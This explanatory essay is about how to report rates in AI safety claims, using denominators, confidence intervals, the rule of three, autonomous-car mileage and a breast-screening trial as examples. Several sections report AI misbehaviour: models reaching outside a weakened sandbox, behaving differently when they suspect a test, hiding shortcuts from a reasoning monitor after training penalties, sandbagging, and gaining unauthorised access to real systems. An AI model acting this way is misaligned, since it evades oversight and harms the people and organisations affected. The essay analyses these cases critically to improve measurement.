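Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot gives "80% fewer harmful replies". The figure comes from a test of 2,000 prompts designed to provoke such replies. The old model gave 50 harmful replies and the new one gave 10, so the rate fell from 2.5% to 0.5%. Because harmful replies were so few, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 61% to 90%.

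The 80% reduction is correct for those prompts, but most people don't write prompts like that. If one real message in 1,000 is as difficult as the test prompts, a random sample of 2 million messages would contain 2,000 difficult ones. The old model would give 50 harmful replies to these, and the new model would give 10. If each model also gave 80 harmful replies to the other 1,998,000 messages, the totals would be 130 and 90, so harmful replies in real use would have fallen by 31%.

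To make a claim about real use, the company has to take that sample and report these parts:

| Part of the claim | In this example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Usable instructions for violence, self-harm or serious crime | A narrower definition for the new model looks like progress |
| Count | 130 harmful replies, then 90 | Readers can't tell 90 events from nine |
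| Denominator | 2 million random replies from each model | A difficult test passes for ordinary use |
| Period | The same four weeks for both models | News events change what people ask |
| Detection method | Software flags replies and people check them, which catches about 90% of harmful ones | A weaker detector lowers the count |
| Comparison group | The old model, with a random split of users | Cautious users may switch to the new model first |
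| Interval | 54–77 per million, then 36–55 | Chance variation looks like a trend |
| Absolute change | 20 fewer per million | A tiny change sounds large |
| Relative change | 31% fewer (interval 9% to 47%) | A large improvement in a rare harm sounds trivial |
| Expected total | About 25,000 a day | A small rate sounds like no harm |

The expected total assumes 500 million replies a day. At 45 per million, the company would detect 22,500 harmful replies if it checked them all. Its method misses 10% of harmful replies, so the expected total is 25,000.

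The claim could then read: "In a random sample of 2 million replies from each model, harmful replies fell by 31% (95% interval 9% to 47%), from 65 to 45 per million. At current use, we expect about 25,000 harmful replies a day, including those we don't detect." The result on difficult prompts can follow as a separate finding. If a few users account for many of the harmful replies, the intervals should be wider.

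### When a test finds nothing

A test with no harmful replies doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p* and the *n* trials are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at 3.7 ÷ *n*.

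| Test prompts, none with a harmful reply | 95% upper bound | Harmful replies this would allow per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The last column applies only if the prompts are a random sample of real messages. The trials also have to be independent. If a company tests a model on 1,000 prompts made by rewording 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, *n* is 50 and the bound is 6% instead of 0.3%.

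Imperfect detection also raises the bound. If the software that grades replies detects only 60% of harmful ones, the bound for 1,000 prompts is 3 ÷ (0.6 × 1,000), or 0.5%. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of its model Mythos 5.1 found no "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Calculating an upper bound from this result requires the number of outputs monitored and the share of sandbagging that the monitoring would detect. That share is hard to estimate because successful sandbagging looks like ordinary failure.

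### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND that examined whether test driving could demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the RAND figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

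No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, according to Fortune (2016). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound would have been 231 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Ten million miles without a death would have lowered it to 30, still about 28 times the human rate.

A car with half the human death rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, which is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths.

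Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper bound on it. To estimate the rate to within about 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive until it had recorded roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability would take millions of miles, if not billions, and that developers would need other ways to test safety.

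One alternative is to count more common events. According to Fortune, the US had 2.29 million road injuries over about 3 trillion miles of driving in 2013, or 76 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to establish the same kind of bound. This is why Waymo can say much more about injuries than about deaths. But a car that avoids most minor crashes might still be bad at avoiding rare deadly ones.

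### One in a million

Suppose a billion people each send a chatbot one message a day, and one reply in a million is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful replies a day, or 365,000 a year. If each person sends ten messages a day, the total rises to 10,000 harmful replies a day.

An individual's risk is still small. Someone who sends ten messages a day has about a 0.36% chance of receiving a harmful reply in a year.

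Readers can easily miss how many cases a very small percentage represents. Anthropic reports that one group of problem behaviours by Mythos 5.1 occurred in "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions (model outputs). Writing the same rate as "fewer than 100 per million" makes it easier to work out that a billion completions could contain almost 100,000 cases.

### How a medical trial reports its results

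A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a good model for AI companies' safety claims. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists who used AI with the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI helped detect cancers and decide which scans needed a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

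The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table also includes cancers found at screening, from an earlier analysis of the trial summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Absolute change | Relative change (95% interval) |
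|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | +1.4 | +29% (+9% to +51%) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | −0.21 | −12% (−35% to +18%) |

The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* let us recover the counts, which were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 screened without it. The headline "AI cuts missed cancers by 12%" would overstate this result, because the confidence interval includes an 18% rise. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from about 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more.

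Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI wasn't much worse, and set the limit in advance at a 20% increase. The upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, which is within the limit. They call the result "non-inferior", which is a weaker claim than "better" and the right one for the main outcome.

The trial also found that sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The denominator is the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers, so if AI found extra tumours that would never have caused harm, sensitivity would rise without helping anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the false alarm rate didn't increase.

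### The CONSORT rule

CONSORT is a shared standard for reporting randomised trials in medicine. For each main outcome, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends reporting the number of people analysed, the result in each group, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the report should give both the absolute and the relative effect.

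Relative effects generalise better across groups than absolute effects do. But *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the standard, warns that reporting only relative effects can overstate a difference when the outcome is rare. In its example, 18.3% of patients on one stomach drug died in hospital, compared with 17.5% on another. The relative increase was 5%, and the estimated absolute increase was 0.93 percentage points.

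Relative effects can also mislead when one kind is mistaken for another. In an example from the 2025 guideline, 46 of 150 patients with usual care had moderate to severe pain after six weeks, compared with 28 of 153 who exercised. The trial's odds ratio was 1.90. A writer could easily turn this into "90% more patients", but the share of patients in pain was only 68% higher with usual care (31% against 18%). The odds ratio gets closer to the ratio of the two shares as the outcome becomes rarer.

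Few researchers follow the rule. Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both effects, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review that found 8%, suggests that journals either enforce the rule or relax it, arguing that the event rate in each group plus one kind of effect can give readers all the information.

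That is a reasonable minimum for AI companies too. Readers can work out the absolute and relative changes from the two rates, but they can't work out either rate from "80% fewer" alone. Many readers won't do the arithmetic, though, and relative reductions tend to sound larger and more persuasive, so a press release should still state both changes.

### Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published tests in which it had deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain what an AI model does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

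The numerator is the number of scenarios in which the model reached outside, and the denominator is the number of scenarios in the test. The rate fell by 36 percentage points, or 92%, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If the three models had the same number of runs, each had at least 359, the smallest number that can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359 runs each, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would differ by a single run, while the fall from Mythos 5 would be far too large to be due to chance.

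The rate per conversation in ordinary use should be much lower than 3.1%, because most users never put the model in a weakened sandbox with outside credentials within reach. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If it behaved better because it suspected a test, 3.1% is too low for similar situations outside testing.

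Suppose Mythos 5.2 never reached outside the sandbox when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in half the scenarios, its rate in the other half was 6.2%. For its rate in the scenarios where it suspected nothing to be as high as Mythos 5's 39%, it would have had to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios.

In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to measure its awareness of being tested. In 43% of transcripts, the readings suggested that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The 43% can't be used to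 correct the 3.1% because the two figures come from different tests. Running each sandbox scenario twice, once with signs of a test and once without, would provide a more useful number.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

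"Shortcuts fell 61%" would therefore be a false claim based on a correct number. The effect on all shortcuts depends on the denominator of the two percentages:

- If they are shares of the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty there were about 54 after it. Unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 20. The total fell by 46%, but hidden shortcuts rose by 77%.
- If they are shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts more than tripled. The total rose as well, unless the model had been openly taking shortcuts in more than 41% of tasks to begin with.

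Either way, the penalty damaged the detection method. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches only the shortcuts the model mentions, so the share of shortcuts it reported fell while its results seemed to show an improvement. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from one faulty training run, so they don't show how often users of a released model would encounter a shortcut.

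### Four incidents out of what?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records that year for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and a fourth incident was later found in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

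Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although it includes one more incident, because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with the conditions that caused the problem. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet, so the number of such tests would be the best denominator. The wider search is still evidence that similar cases weren't common elsewhere, but only as far as its automated filter worked, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the filter had flagged.

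The rate was much higher in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The 21% applies to that challenge under those conditions, not to people using Claude at work.

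### Fewer blocks and more bugs

Some claims give a relative change in something that isn't clearly good or bad. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by 40%, which implies that about three-quarters of the earlier blocks were for cybersecurity.

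Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more dangerous requests getting through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To support that with rates, a company would report, for both versions, the number of blocks per million requests and the share of known dangerous requests that the filter misses.

Another result from the same release is much easier to check because it includes the denominator and both rates. In a test of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. A reader can calculate that Mythos found about 152 more, an increase of 8.3 percentage points or a relative increase of 10.2%, and that it missed 44% fewer. The test doesn't measure what share of undiscovered vulnerabilities Mythos would find, because researchers had already found all 1,829.

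### Objections to absolute rates

A tiny absolute rate can make a catastrophic risk look negligible. If each conversation with a model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, a billion conversations a day would lead to one epidemic every 2.7 years on average. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher than one in a trillion would take 3 trillion conversations without an epidemic, or more than eight years of use.

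This objection is right about catastrophes, and relative rates don't solve the problem either. Evidence about catastrophic risk has to come from something other than counting incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses catastrophic harm through separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards are likely to limit harm. Critics can challenge each claim, though words like "unlikely" can be interpreted in many ways. A company that publishes a rate for everyday harms should also state which severe harms the rate can't rule out, and describe every severe incident individually.

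Another objection is that test rates depend on how hard the scenarios are. A company can lower its rate by writing easier ones, while a company that searches hard for weaknesses will look worse. That is a good reason not to compare rates from different companies' tests, but difficult scenarios are still an efficient way to find failures and to compare models tested on the same ones. In the invented example, 2,000 difficult prompts produced 50 harmful replies from the old model, while a random sample would have needed about 770,000 messages to produce as many. Estimating how often users encounter those failures requires a sample of real use, or at least an estimate of how common such scenarios are.

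Companies may also object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. A rate from a random sample doesn't reveal them, since "45 per million in a sample of 2 million" is compatible with any number of users. Publishing the expected total with the rate does reveal them, because dividing the total by the rate gives the amount of use. A company can avoid this by publishing the exact rate, giving the total as a range, such as "between 10,000 and 100,000 a day", and letting an independent auditor check both against the real figures.
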